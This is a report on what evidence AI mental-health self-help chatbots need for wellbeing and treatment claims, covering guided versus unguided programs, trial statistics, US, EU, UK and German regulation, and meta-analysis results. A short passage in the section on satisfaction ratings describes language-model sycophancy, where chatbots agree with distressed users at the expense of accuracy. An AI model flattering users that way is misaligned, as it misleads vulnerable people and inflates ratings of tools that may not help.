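# Evidence standards for AI self-help tools used without human support

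## Guided, unguided and AI self-help

Self-help programs for mental health are courses that people work through on a website or in an app, usually to ease low mood, anxiety, poor sleep or loneliness. Most draw on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which trains people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits and is called internet-based CBT (iCBT) when delivered online. In guided programs, a person reads the user's exercises and writes back, while in unguided programs the user works alone. Developers have recently added AI self-help tools, which are chatbots or apps that people use without a clinician and that generate replies with a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to write text of its own).

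Makers of AI self-help tools want to claim publicly that users feel or function better for using them. Researchers have tested older self-help programs for more than twenty years. Relying on those results would save a lot of time and money, but whether they apply to AI tools depends on what the older programs consisted of, and especially on what the human helper did in the guided ones.

### One program in three forms

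In guided self-help, a trained person gives support or feedback related to the program's therapeutic content. Unguided self-help has no human support on the content, though the program may send automatic reminders and someone may help with a lost password. Purely unguided self-help also has no reminders or encouragement, human or automated. Harrer, Miguel and colleagues (2025) sorted 168 trials along these lines in *Effectiveness of digital interventions for eight mental disorders*. They classed programs as purely unguided only if they had no motivational messages, reminder emails, or scheduled phone calls or visits to check on progress.

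SOLUS-D, a German-language course for lonely adults, shows the difference well because Seewer, Skoko and colleagues (2024), in *Efficacy of an Internet-based self-help intervention with human guidance or automated messages*, gave the same material to different people in all three forms. A typical participant was a woman in her mid-forties who lived alone and had felt lonely for years. The course has nine modules of text, video and exercises, plus a diary. The researchers recommended one module a week, which took about 50 minutes.

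In the guided form, participants work through a module each week. A coach then reviews their work and sends a personal message inside the program, commenting on the work and answering questions. The coaches are psychologists in further training or students close to finishing a master's degree, and they spent about 17 minutes a week on each participant. If a participant stays away for a week, the coach sends a standard reminder, and keeps doing so for up to three weeks.

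The unguided form has the same module and diary, but no coach reads anything. Once a week she gets an automatic email that sums up the last module and announces the next one. The researchers told participants beforehand that no human sent these emails. She can still write to the study team if the site fails to load.

People on the trial's waiting list got the purely unguided form after ten weeks. The woman now has the module, the diary and an address for questions, but she has to think of writing to it herself. She gets no message if she skips this week, or if she skips the next one too.

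People in a trial of an unguided program can have more human contact than people who download an app on their own. In one trial, a trained student first interviewed participants by telephone to check for diagnoses that would have ruled them out. Harrer and colleagues warn that contacts like this may support people in trials of supposedly unguided programs. A maker who relies on results from such trials should consider that the app's own users will have had no interview.

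The person guiding self-help need not be a therapist. The Canadian depression guideline, *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update*, accepts lay coaches and peer supporters, who may advise users live or reply later by email or text. In England's public talking-therapy services, guidance usually consists of one written message a week, according to *IAPT and the internet* (2020). The message includes feedback on the client's work, details of the next module and encouragement to continue. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) estimates that guidance takes roughly 20 minutes per patient per week, which is the main reason for wanting to automate it.

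A panel of 22 specialists agreed that "guided" and "unguided" mean different things to different authors (Smoktunowicz, Barak and colleagues, 2020, *Consensus statement on the problem of terminology in psychological interventions*). In the British trial *Computerised cognitive behaviour therapy (cCBT) as treatment for depression in primary care* (2015), callers phoned people weekly to support them and encourage them to finish one of two programs, Beating the Blues or MoodGYM. The Canadian guideline counts encouragement from a coach as guidance, but under the definition that Harrer and colleagues used, calls that never touched the therapeutic content would leave the program unguided. It is therefore worth checking what participants received before trusting the label.

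### From computerised CBT to language models

Gega, Swift and colleagues (2012), in *Computerised therapy for depression with clinician vs. assistant*, describe computerised CBT as standardised, automated and interactive self-help on a computer. Developers first put CBT on computers in the 1990s, according to the review *Internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy for affective disorders, anxiety disorders and somatic conditions* (2024). Internet delivery later removed the need for a disc or a clinic terminal.

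ODIN, short for Overcoming Depression on the Internet, was an early web program. In *Overcoming Depression on the Internet (ODIN)*, Clarke, Reid and colleagues (2002) mailed brochures to almost 14,000 members of an American health plan, then gave 144 of those who agreed to take part access to the site and 155 no access. In a second early trial, *Overcoming Depression on the Internet (ODIN) (2)*, Clarke, Eubanks and colleagues (2005) added postcard or telephone reminders to encourage people to use the site more.

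*Directions for the International Society for Research on Internet Interventions (ISRII)* counted just over 25 randomised trials of internet mental health programs by early 2006. *From research to routine care* (2024) reports that a December 2023 search of the medical database PubMed returned 1,325 trials for internet CBT. Phone apps came later and are still a minority of the programs tested. Of the 168 trials that Harrer and colleagues pooled, 137 tested web or computer programs and 18 tested mobile ones.

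Conversational self-help programs also predate today's chatbots. Deprexis, described in the German trial protocol *The EVIDENT-trial* (2013), presents its ten main modules as a simulated conversation. It explains a technique, prompts the user to say how it went and selects the next passage based on the answer. Its developers offered it with and without a human coach. Woebot delivered its whole course in a chat window. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) tested it over two weeks in a trial with 70 people aged 18 to 28 from a university community. Sessions lasted five to ten minutes and opened with a question about the user's mood, followed by a short exercise. *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health* (2026), a trial that used Woebot, reports that the app has been withdrawn.

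Woebot was a scripted, or rule-based, chatbot. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) defines such chatbots as software that follows decision trees, keyword matches or fixed options and cannot write its own text. Chatbots built on language models write each reply as they go. They became widely used after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and mental health companies soon built on the same technology.

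One example is Limbic Care, an app that offers open conversation for emotional support, CBT exercises in dialogue form, and "guided sessions" in which software analyses the conversation and recommends an exercise. A second layer of software screens what the user types for signs of crisis and checks what the model writes. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the app at the company that makes it. The review *Efficacy of AI-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy interventions for anxiety and depressive symptoms* (2026) covers 16 randomised trials published from 2018 to 2025. All 16 tested systems with rule-based parts, and only one also used generative AI.

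### Where a chatbot belongs

An AI self-help tool has no human helper, so by the definition above it is unguided, but it does several of a helper's jobs. Smoktunowicz and colleagues list some of these jobs: fixing technical problems, building rapport, helping clients understand the material, prompting them to finish, and giving clinically informed feedback. A weekly reminder email does one of these jobs, while a language-model chatbot at least attempts most of them, at any hour and in reply to what the user has just typed.

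Researchers have classified automated support in incompatible ways. In *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes*, Sekizawa and colleagues (2026) studied a Japanese program in which users write down an upsetting situation and the thoughts that came with it. Software trained on 28,718 earlier records responds with a sympathetic message from an animated character, and may also point out when the user has entered a feeling where a thought should go. In the comparison version, the character offers little more than "Uh-huh". The researchers call both versions "unguided, fully self-administered".

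By contrast, *Assessing the Short-Term Efficacy of Digital Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Insomnia* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), a Hong Kong trial, counts a chatbot as a form of coaching, alongside a research assistant and a therapist. It calls only the group without the chatbot "unguided", yet that group's app set a personal sleep schedule each week from the user's diary. *Web-Based, Human-Guided, or Computer-Guided Transdiagnostic Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in University Students* (2024) calls a treatment "computer-guided" because it sent automatic messages after each module. McFadyen and colleagues call Limbic Care "self-guided" even though it includes guided sessions.

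The study by Hlynsson and colleagues is a borderline case of guided self-help. A language model drafted the weekly feedback on each participant's homework, and a licensed psychologist read every message before it was sent, which makes the program guided. But the psychologist changed none of the messages, so participants read exactly what the model had written.

These labels affect pooled results, because reviewers who combine trials have to put each one in a category. If they classify a chatbot that offers sympathy as "unguided", the average for unguided programs partly reflects automated sympathy. Classifying it as "guided" mixes the effect of software into the average for human help.

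Whether software could stand in for the helper depends on what the helper contributes. Some of the work is text, such as a comment on an exercise or a reminder to open the next module, and a language model can produce text. *Embodied Conversational Agents in Clinical Psychology*, a 2017 review, raised the question of whether automated characters could bridge the gap between guided and unguided programs. But the coaching that Seewer and colleagues designed rests on a theory called supportive accountability, which holds that people keep going because they feel answerable to another person. A chatbot can ask why the user missed a week, but the user is not answering to a person.

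Users may still feel something similar towards software. Researchers studying Woebot thought this plausible enough to give users a questionnaire on working alliance, which is the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on goals and tasks. *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent* (2021) reports that they invited people to complete it three to five days after signing up.

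A helper also monitors the user's progress. In the guided version of deprexis, the coach can see how much a participant uses the program and how their symptoms are changing. Limbic Care can detect signs of crisis and direct the user to crisis services, but nobody follows up when someone uses it without a clinician involved.

Clinicians can read every sentence of a fixed program before release, whether it is guided or unguided, but not everything a language model will write, because it produces new sentences for each user. Language models also sometimes make false statements, a known weakness that Du and colleagues discuss. A good safety record for fixed text is therefore little evidence of what a chatbot might write to a distressed person.

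AI tools may produce results similar to those of unguided programs. A chatbot could also do part of a human helper's work and produce results closer to those of guided programs, or it could do worse than a plain web course. Until someone has tested a particular tool, it is sensible to assume that its benefits are similar to those of an unguided program, but its risks may be greater.

### Reading a trial

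Only trials can settle the matter, and they come with some vocabulary.

A *randomised trial* assigns people to groups by chance. Seewer and colleagues had a computer allocate 243 lonely adults, 98 to a version of the program with a coach, 97 to a version with automatic emails and 48 to a waiting list. Random allocation made the groups similar at the start. Their average ages, for example, were 46.2, 45.6 and 45.2.

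The 48 people on the waiting list were the *control group*, which shows what happens without the program. Suppose app users go from 12 points on a depression scale to 8, while people on a waiting list go from 12 to 10. Only 2 of the app users' 4 points of improvement can be due to the app. People often sign up when they feel at their worst, and some would have recovered anyway. Control groups differ in what they get. The 155 people without access to ODIN could use their usual care, whereas McFadyen and colleagues gave their control group a CBT workbook as a PDF.

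Many of these trials use the *PHQ-9*, a nine-question questionnaire on symptoms of depression over the past two weeks. Each answer scores 0 to 3, so totals range from 0 to 27, with higher totals meaning worse symptoms. The conventional threshold for probable major depression is 10. Someone would score 10 by answering "several days" (1 point) to six questions, "more than half the days" (2 points) to two and "not at all" (0 points) to the last.

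Scales for sleep, loneliness and depression have different ranges, so researchers convert the difference between groups into an *effect size* by dividing the difference in average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. With final averages of 8 and 10 and a standard deviation of 5, the effect size is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Papers report it as *d* or as *g*, which corrects for small samples; in a trial with 20 people, a *d* of 0.40 becomes a *g* of 0.38. The same two-point difference gives a larger effect size when scores vary less. If a trial admits only people with similar scores, the standard deviation might be 4, which would give an effect size of 0.5.

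A *confidence interval* shows how precisely a trial has estimated an effect. If a trial were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 of the usual 95% intervals would contain the true effect. With 100 people in each group, an estimated effect of 0.4 has an interval from about 0.12 to 0.68. With 25 in each group, the interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.96, which includes zero, so researchers cannot rule out that the app had no effect.

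A *meta-analysis* combines several trials into one estimate and gives more weight to the more precise ones. If three trials with 50, 200 and 400 participants find effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the plain average is 0.37, but weighting by size gives 0.26. Harrer and colleagues used a method that assumes programs truly differ in how well they work. It gives small trials somewhat more weight than weighting by size does, so its estimate here would fall between 0.26 and 0.37.

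The meta-analysis also includes a prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a future trial should fall. For example, a pooled effect of 0.3 might have a confidence interval of 0.2 to 0.4 and a prediction interval of −0.2 to 0.8. The prediction interval is more relevant to someone launching a new tool, but it applies only if the tool resembles the programs in the pool.

Ordinary meta-analyses use the averages that trials publish. An *individual participant data meta-analysis* uses each participant's own records, which the original researchers have to share. If ten trials each include 100 people, 8 of them severely depressed, researchers can't learn much about those 8 from any single trial, and the published averages don't show their results separately. The combined records include 80 such participants, so researchers can better examine whom a program suits. They can also count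 the people who got worse by more than measurement error would explain.

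## What each kind of wellbeing claim has to show

A wellbeing claim is a public statement that a tool makes people feel or function better, without saying that it treats an illness. Makers often combine several claims. One app store page can include a 4.8-star rating, a promise of calm in five minutes and a hint of relief from depression. A study that supports one of these may provide no evidence for the others. The table lists six claims, from the easiest to support to the hardest.

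| Claim | What a study has to find | What falls short | Smallest adequate study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users like it | Most people who tried it would use it again | Ratings from people who chose to leave one | A survey of everyone who signed up, including those who left |
| Users feel better after a session | Mood rises more than after the same time spent on something else | Mood ratings before and after the session | A trial that randomly assigns people, or occasions, to a session or another activity |
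| Wellbeing improves over months | People offered the tool end up with higher wellbeing than people not offered it | Improvement among those who kept using it | A randomised trial that lasts as long as the claim and follows everyone |
| Symptoms fall | Symptoms fall further than in the control group, by enough to matter | A fall in the users' own average | A randomised trial in people who have the symptoms |
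| It treats a disorder | More people with the diagnosis recover than in the control group | Lower scores among people nobody diagnosed | Randomised trials in diagnosed people, with follow-up after treatment ends |
| It is safe | Harm is no more common than without the tool, and rare given the number of users | An absence of complaints | A trial that looks for harm in both groups, then monitoring after release |

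### From liking to safety

A satisfaction score mostly reflects the views of people who kept using the app. Suppose 1,000 people download an app, 100 still use it a month later, and 90 of those would recommend it. The maker can truthfully advertise 90% satisfaction among its users, although only 9% of the people who tried the app said they would recommend it. Surveying everyone who signed up solves that problem, but people can like a chatbot that does them no good. Language models tend to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, which is known as sycophancy. The *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, reports that military psychiatrist Anthony Becker described sycophancy to the agency's advisers as a major weakness. Users may enjoy the agreement and rate the app highly because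 of it.

Ratings before and after a session can't show on their own that the session helped, because many bad moods lift within the hour anyway. A maker can test this cheaply by having the app randomly offer either the chatbot or ten minutes of music each time someone opens it, then ask for a mood rating. A few hundred sessions could give a usable answer within weeks, but only about mood right after a session. Someone could feel a point better after each of twenty sessions and still end the month where she started, because each lift had faded by morning.

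A claim that an app improves wellbeing for months needs months of data. The trial of Woebot by Fitzpatrick and colleagues lasted two weeks, so it could not show whether any benefit lasted that long. Researchers also have to follow up with everyone they randomised, including people who opened the app only once, because those who feel worse may be the first to leave.

Symptoms are narrower than wellbeing, and a study testing whether a tool reduces them needs participants who have them at the start. Someone who begins at 3 on the PHQ-9 has little room to improve. The size of the difference between groups also matters. With 5,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 5, a gap of 0.3 points on the PHQ-9 would be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it. But the effect size would be 0.06, and changing one answer by one step moves a person's score by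 a whole point.

To claim that a tool treats depression, its maker needs trial participants who have been diagnosed by a clinician or through a structured interview, since a high PHQ-9 score alone is not a diagnosis. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) explains that, because many people in mental health trials improve on a placebo, trials of such devices typically randomise people to the device or to a sham or active control that matches it in everything except the therapeutic part.

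No single trial can support an unqualified claim that a tool is safe. If none of 100 users comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be about 3%, or 3,000 people among 100,000 users. Trials also often exclude people at risk of suicide, who can still download the released app. A maker can honestly state which harms researchers looked for, in whom, for how long, and how often they found them in each group.

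### One advertisement, rewritten

An imaginary app has the slogan "Clinically proven to beat anxiety and leave you happier for good". Its maker has run one decent trial. Researchers recruited 300 adults who said they felt stressed, without diagnosing any of them, and gave half the app and half a self-help workbook. After eight weeks, the app group scored 2 points lower on a stress questionnaire that runs from 0 to 40. The standard deviation was 7, so the effect size was 0.29, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.4 to 3.6 points. The groups did not differ on a wellbeing questionnaire, and the researchers took no measurements after week eight.

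Very little of the slogan survives this. The trial measured stress, so "anxiety" has to go, and "beat" goes with it because the difference was small. "Happier" contradicts the wellbeing result. "For good" should become "after eight weeks". "Clinically proven" is a grand phrase for one trial whose interval comes close to zero. The trial would support this instead:

"In an eight-week trial of 300 stressed adults, those offered the app ended about 2 points lower on a 40-point stress scale than those offered a workbook. The app is not a treatment for anxiety disorders."

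The word "offered" matters because the comparison includes people who gave up on the app. Stating the 2 points lets readers decide whether that is worth their time. On a poster, "May slightly reduce stress" is enough if the rest is one tap away. The sentence about anxiety disorders is there because of advertising law.

### What US advertising law requires

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) holds companies responsible for what their advertisements imply as well as what they state. *It's Not Just for Dietary Supplements Anymore*, by the law firm King & Spalding, describes an example from the health products guidance that FTC staff issued in 2022. Because snoring is a primary symptom of sleep apnea, the FTC would consider an advertisement for nasal strips sold for snoring deceptive unless the company either had evidence that the strips treat sleep apnea or made clear that they do not. Persistent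 low mood is a primary symptom of depression, so by the same reasoning, an app that promises to lift it may be making a depression claim even if it never mentions depression.

The FTC's guidance covers health apps as well as foods and supplements, the National Law Review notes. FTC staff expect companies to back health benefits with randomised trials in humans. They set no minimum number of trials and care more about quality than quantity, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues New Guidance Regarding Health Products*. They also want results to be both statistically significant and clinically meaningful. The 0.3-point difference on the PHQ-9 would be statistically significant but probably not clinically meaningful.

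Some lawyers think the FTC has overreached. The law firm Kelley Drye argues in *Misguided* that the agency's 1998 guidance set a flexible standard, under which randomised trials were the most reliable evidence but not the only acceptable kind. Staff guidance is also not a statute, so a company could defend weaker evidence in court. The dispute matters less for a claim that a chatbot reduces stress than for a claim about a vitamin, because randomising people to an app is cheap.

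### The US line between wellness and treatment

The FTC generally acts on advertisements that are already running. The FDA can require evidence before a product goes on sale, but only if the product is a medical device, which depends mainly on the maker's intended use. In 2016 Congress excluded software for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle from the legal definition of a device, if it is unrelated to any disease.

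The FDA's guidance *General Wellness* (2026), reissued on 6 January, explains how the agency applies that exclusion. A maker can claim without FDA review that its product helps people relax, manage stress, sleep, concentrate or feel better about themselves. A claim that the product helps treat an anxiety disorder falls outside the policy. Mood, happiness and loneliness are not on the FDA's list, so a maker that promises to improve them would have to argue that they belong to a "general state of health".

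A maker may name a condition if it uses set wording. The FDA's example is software that records sleep, work and exercise and, as part of a healthy lifestyle, "may help living well with anxiety". The agency allows this where experts generally accept that the healthy habit helps with the condition. The evidence is then about sleep or exercise, so nobody has to test the app.

The FDA's wellness policy applies only to low-risk products. A product does not qualify if it pierces the skin, sits inside the body, or uses technology, such as a laser, that could endanger people without specific controls. None of the policy's nine worked examples is a chatbot. The FDA also states that a product's inclusion under the policy does not show that it is safe or effective, so an advertisement that cites compliance gives no evidence of either.

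Careful wording may not be enough to keep an app on the wellness side. The FDA can infer a maker's intention from a product's design and distribution as well as its label, so an app that takes users through a course of therapy for depression could be a device despite a disclaimer. But the agency chooses not to enforce its rules against some software that meets the definition of a device. One example in its executive summary is an app that gives people with psychiatric diagnoses a coping "skill of the day" to use when they feel more anxious.

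### What the FDA's advisers wanted from an AI therapist

Software that treats a disorder usually needs FDA review before sale. By November 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, none of them for mental health, and fewer than twenty digital mental health devices without AI. Adam Moen, whose company sells a mental health app, reports in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (2026) that the agency's list of AI devices held 1,614 authorisations at the end of September 2026, but still no generative AI product for a mental health condition.

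On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, what evidence should be required for a hypothetical prescription chatbot that treats major depression in adults who are not in therapy. Members wanted comparisons stronger than a waiting list and few restrictions on who could join the trials. They also asked for outcomes beyond the PHQ-9, such as how well people function day to day, and for a count of the times the chatbot missed a safety problem.

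The FDA then asked about the same chatbot sold without a prescription, and members became much more cautious. For people already diagnosed, they would consider it only for mild depression, with evidence as strong as for supervised use. They saw a substantially greater risk in a chatbot that also made the diagnosis, because it would have to rule out other illnesses and detect suicidal thoughts, which they believed current systems could not do reliably. A chatbot that diagnosed and treated several conditions worried them most.

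The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records two further suggestions. Trials might have to show that an autonomous device performs as well as one with human involvement, and independent investigators should run them over a substantial period. To meet the first, the maker of an AI self-help tool would have to test it against guided self-help, and showing that two good treatments are about equal takes far more participants than showing that one beats a waiting list.

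This was advice, and the FDA has not turned it into rules. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices of all kinds. The agency's own page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA proposes to judge risk by how directly the software steers or takes an action and by the consequences of a wrong output. It leaves open which generative AI functions are devices at all, as the law firm Covington points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and formal policy could be months or years away. Patients, providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments, Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

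A few products can reach patients with treatment claims that the FDA has not checked. Under a pilot scheme called TEMPO, the agency does not intend to enforce premarket authorisation for selected devices that providers use in a particular Medicare payment model. Their makers must collect and report data from real use. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the devices work for these uses. One of them, from the company behind Limbic Care, is a telephone service in which an AI voice agent delivers CBT for anxiety or depression under a clinician's oversight, according to MedTech Dive. Data from real use usually lack a control group, so on their own they would support little more than a before-and-after claim.

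### Britain, the European Union and Germany

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 similarly covers software that its maker intends for diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, treating or alleviating disease, and its preamble excludes software for lifestyle and wellbeing purposes. A chatbot sold to treat depression therefore needs a clinical evaluation, while one sold only to help people unwind needs no clinical evidence under the regulation. An independent body normally has to assess software before sale if it supplies information used to make treatment decisions, whereas makers can assess most devices in the lowest class themselves.

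Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published guidance on digital mental health tools in February 2025. Under the guidance, whether a tool is a medical device depends on its maker's intended purpose and what the software can do. A digital leaflet about depression is unlikely to be a medical device, but a program that tailors therapy to a patient with depression probably is one.

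The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, has a separate evidence standards framework for digital health products. Companies can sell an app without meeting it, but it helps health service buyers decide what evidence to ask for. The requirements depend on what the product does, and are lighter for a tool that encourages healthy habits than for one that treats a condition. For a treatment, NICE looks for a study showing that the tool works compared with existing care.

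Germany has gone further by tying payment to evidence. Since 2020, doctors and psychotherapists have been able to prescribe apps from an official register, and statutory health insurers pay for them. Only medical devices qualify, so a pure wellbeing app cannot apply. The maker needs a comparative study showing either a medical benefit or an improvement in how patients manage their condition or receive care. A maker without such a study can get a provisional place on the register, normally for a year, while it runs one. Deprexis, the simulated conversation from the EVIDENT trial, is on the register. The German scheme and the American pilot both allow use before full proof, but a maker with a provisional place on the German register must produce a comparative study by a deadline or lose that place.

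### Should wellness claims need review?

In each of these places, a company can sell a chatbot for relaxation or everyday stress without any authority first reviewing evidence that it works. Thomas Hull, a psychologist at Slingshot AI, defended this arrangement at the FDA's meeting. His company makes Ash, a chatbot for stress and relationship problems. He argued that people are turning to generative AI because they cannot get other help, and that well-designed products can benefit them at low risk under the existing rules. The heads of two small companies complained to the committee about slow and costly reviews. If reviews drove specialist apps off the market, users might turn to general chatbots, which were not built for the purpose.

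Some evidence supports Hull's side. Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates digital health products for insurers and employers, told the committee that self-guided tools work for people with mild to moderate depression or anxiety who have no other treatment, and that they generally save money. But committee member John Torous objected that many of the underlying studies used waiting lists or inactive controls, and Pearson agreed that the concern was valid. The finding also covers self-guided tools as a group, so we can infer little from it about any particular chatbot.

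Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research non-profit, criticized the distinction between wellness and mental health, saying that the categories overlap and that a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. She also doubted that people who avoid therapy would heed warnings. Hull had told the committee that Ash relies on such warnings, with repeated notices that it cannot diagnose and that users should pair it with professional care. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association added that people use products differently from how companies market them.

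Zuckerman's argument is more convincing on safety. A relaxation app that plays music carries the same small risk whoever uses it. A chatbot's risk depends on what the user types and what the model writes back, and neither changes when the maker advertises stress relief instead of therapy. Hull's position is easier to accept on benefit, because someone who tries a stress app that does nothing has lost a little time and money, and the FTC can act against a false advertisement afterward.

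This suggests treating benefit and safety separately. Modest benefit claims would need no review before sale, but any chatbot that invites people to discuss their distress would need a safety check. Leo Celi and a colleague at MIT described one such check to the committee, in which makers would give independent researchers, clinicians and patients access to the model so they could test it with simulated users in crisis. In the United States, Congress excluded healthy-lifestyle software from the definition of a device without mentioning risk. The FDA may therefore lack the power to demand this check from an app that makes only wellness claims, unless Congress changes the law.

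## How much people gained from programs without human support

In trials of internet-based cognitive behavioral therapy (iCBT) for depression, people offered an unguided program finished about one point better on the PHQ-9 than people receiving their usual care, and two and a half points better than people on a waiting list. People who also had a human helper gained a little under one point more, but that advantage had disappeared by six months after they joined. These figures come from *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (2021), an individual participant data meta-analysis by Karyotaki, Efthimiou and colleagues. They requested participants' records from 42 trials and received them from 39, covering 9,751 people.

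The researchers could use the records of 8,107 participants. Most of the others had filled in depression scales that do not convert to PHQ-9 points, or had started with a score below 5, the threshold for mild symptoms. The programs averaged eight sessions over nine weeks. The researchers left out programs that ran only on a smartphone, so these results come from websites.

Only five of the trials compared a guided version with an unguided one. Most compared a single version with a waiting list or usual care. Karyotaki and colleagues therefore ran a network meta-analysis, which also compares two treatments indirectly, using trials that tested each against a third. Guided programs beat usual care by 1.7 points and unguided programs by 0.9, so guidance appears to add 0.8. That subtraction is valid only if the trials of guided and unguided programs were similar. In the five direct comparisons,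 guidance added 0.6 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 1.6. This is consistent with the network estimate, but the interval includes zero, so these five trials alone could not show whether guidance helps.

The table gives the network's estimates in PHQ-9 points, with 95% intervals. A positive number means that the first-named option did better.

| Comparison | End of program | 6 months after joining | 12 months after joining |
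|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided against usual care | 0.9 (0.3 to 1.5) | 1.0 (0.5 to 1.5) | 0.6 (0.0 to 1.1) |
| Guided against usual care | 1.7 (1.1 to 2.3) | 1.1 (0.5 to 1.7) | 0.5 (−0.1 to 1.1) |
| Guided against unguided | 0.8 (0.2 to 1.4) | 0.1 (−0.3 to 0.6) | 0.0 (−0.5 to 0.4) |

Unguided users kept most of their small lead over usual care, while guided users lost their extra gain and ended up level with unguided users. A shortage of data does not explain this loss. Only eight trials measured symptoms at each later date, but they included more than 3,700 people. At 12 months, the upper limit of the interval for guidance's advantage was 0.4, below the 0.8 advantage at the end of the program.

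Unguided users improved more than people in usual care when each person was compared only with others in the same trial. The groups' overall averages misleadingly favor usual care because they mix patients from different trials. On those averages, unguided users' scores fell 5.0 points, from 14.2 to 9.2, while scores in usual care fell 5.4 points, from 15.2 to 9.8.

Karyotaki and colleagues also counted the people whose scores had at least halved by the end of the program. This happened for 48% of people with guidance from a helper and 37% of those without it, so a helper means about 11 more in every 100.

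### Milder and more severe depression

Human support made more difference for people who were more depressed at the start. Among people with moderate symptoms, 46% of guided users and 39% of unguided users halved their depression scores. Among those with moderately severe symptoms, which begin at 15 points, the figures were 55% and 40%, so the unguided rate barely changed.

To show what this means for individuals, Karyotaki and colleagues used their statistical model to predict results for four invented patients. The table gives the predictions in PHQ-9 points.

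| Patient | Starting score | Gain from unguided program over usual care | Further gain from guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 35, single, unemployed | 25 | 1.1 (0.1 to 2.2) | 2.2 (0.8 to 3.6) |
| Woman of 41, single, employed | 14 | 0.9 (0.2 to 1.7) | 0.9 (0.1 to 1.7) |
| Man of 55, in a relationship, employed | 10 | 1.1 (0.3 to 1.9) | 0.2 (−0.7 to 1.2) |
| Man of 65, in a relationship, neither employed nor unemployed | 8 | 1.2 (0.1 to 2.4) | −0.2 (−1.5 to 1.1) |

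An unguided program improves the score by about one point in every row. One point matters more to the man who starts at 8 than to the woman who starts at 25, and she would gain another 2.2 points with support. Most people who download a wellbeing app probably resemble the men in the last two rows, for whom a helper seems to add little. But the intervals in those rows are wide, and Karyotaki and colleagues warn that they cannot rule out a worthwhile benefit from guidance even in mild depression. They suggest telling people who sign up for fully automated programs that they might benefit from support.

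### Against a family doctor's care

An average over many trials can hide how a program performs in an ordinary clinic. *Computerised cognitive behaviour therapy (cCBT) as treatment for depression in primary care*, the British trial of Beating the Blues and MoodGYM, is the largest independent test in that setting. Karyotaki and colleagues class both programs as unguided, although participants received weekly phone calls.

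The researchers recruited 691 patients from 83 general practices. Their average PHQ-9 score was nearly 17, and 71% had been depressed before. All of them kept their usual care, in which doctors could prescribe and refer as they saw fit. Within a year, 84% of the usual-care patients whose records the researchers checked received medication for depression.

After four months, 44% of the patients with usual care alone still scored 10 or more, compared with 50% of those who also had Beating the Blues and 49% of those who also had MoodGYM. On average, the Beating the Blues group scored 0.7 points worse than the usual-care group, with an interval from 0.5 better to 1.9 worse. That interval excludes even the 0.9-point benefit in the pooled analysis. At 12 months, 30% of the MoodGYM group still scored 10 or more, compared with 40% of the usual-care group, but by 24 months the difference was no longer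 statistically significant.

The researchers blame low use. The median patient completed two of the eight Beating the Blues sessions, or one of the six in MoodGYM, and about a fifth never logged in. In the usual-care group, 19% said they had used computerised CBT anyway, which would have narrowed any difference between the groups. The trial was also too small to detect a one-point benefit reliably. Still, both programs had worked in earlier trials led by their developers, and neither worked when independent researchers offered it to doctors' ordinary patients. This gives buyers good reason to give less weight to a developer's own trial until someone else has repeated it.

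*Effect of Computer-Assisted Cognitive Behavior Therapy vs Usual Care on Depression* reports a contrasting result from a smaller American trial of 175 adults in primary care. Patients who received computer-assisted CBT in addition to usual care did significantly better on the PHQ-9 than those who received usual care alone, and more than twice as many recovered. However, this kind of treatment still involves a clinician, though for less time, so the result is better evidence for guided programs than for unguided ones.

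### Eight disorders

Depression is the most studied condition but not the one in which unguided programs do best. Harrer and colleagues pooled trials with 22,144 patients across eight disorders and, unlike Karyotaki and colleagues, included only trials that had confirmed the diagnosis by clinical interview. The table gives their effect sizes at the end of the program, compared with all control groups in the first two effect columns and with usual care alone in the last.

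| Disorder | Trials | Guided | Unguided | Unguided against usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 49 | 0.62 | 0.72 (0.45 to 0.98) | 0.38 (0.13 to 0.63) |
| Insomnia | 37 | 1.05 | 0.88 (0.72 to 1.05) | 0.90 (0.63 to 1.17) |
| Social anxiety | 26 | 0.88 | 0.72 (0.37 to 1.06) | too little data |
| Post-traumatic stress | 15 | 0.67 | 0.19 (−0.35 to 0.74) | too little data |
| Panic disorder | 15 | 1.12 | too little data | too little data |
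| Generalised anxiety | 12 | 0.80 | 0.79 (−0.63 to 2.22) | too little data |
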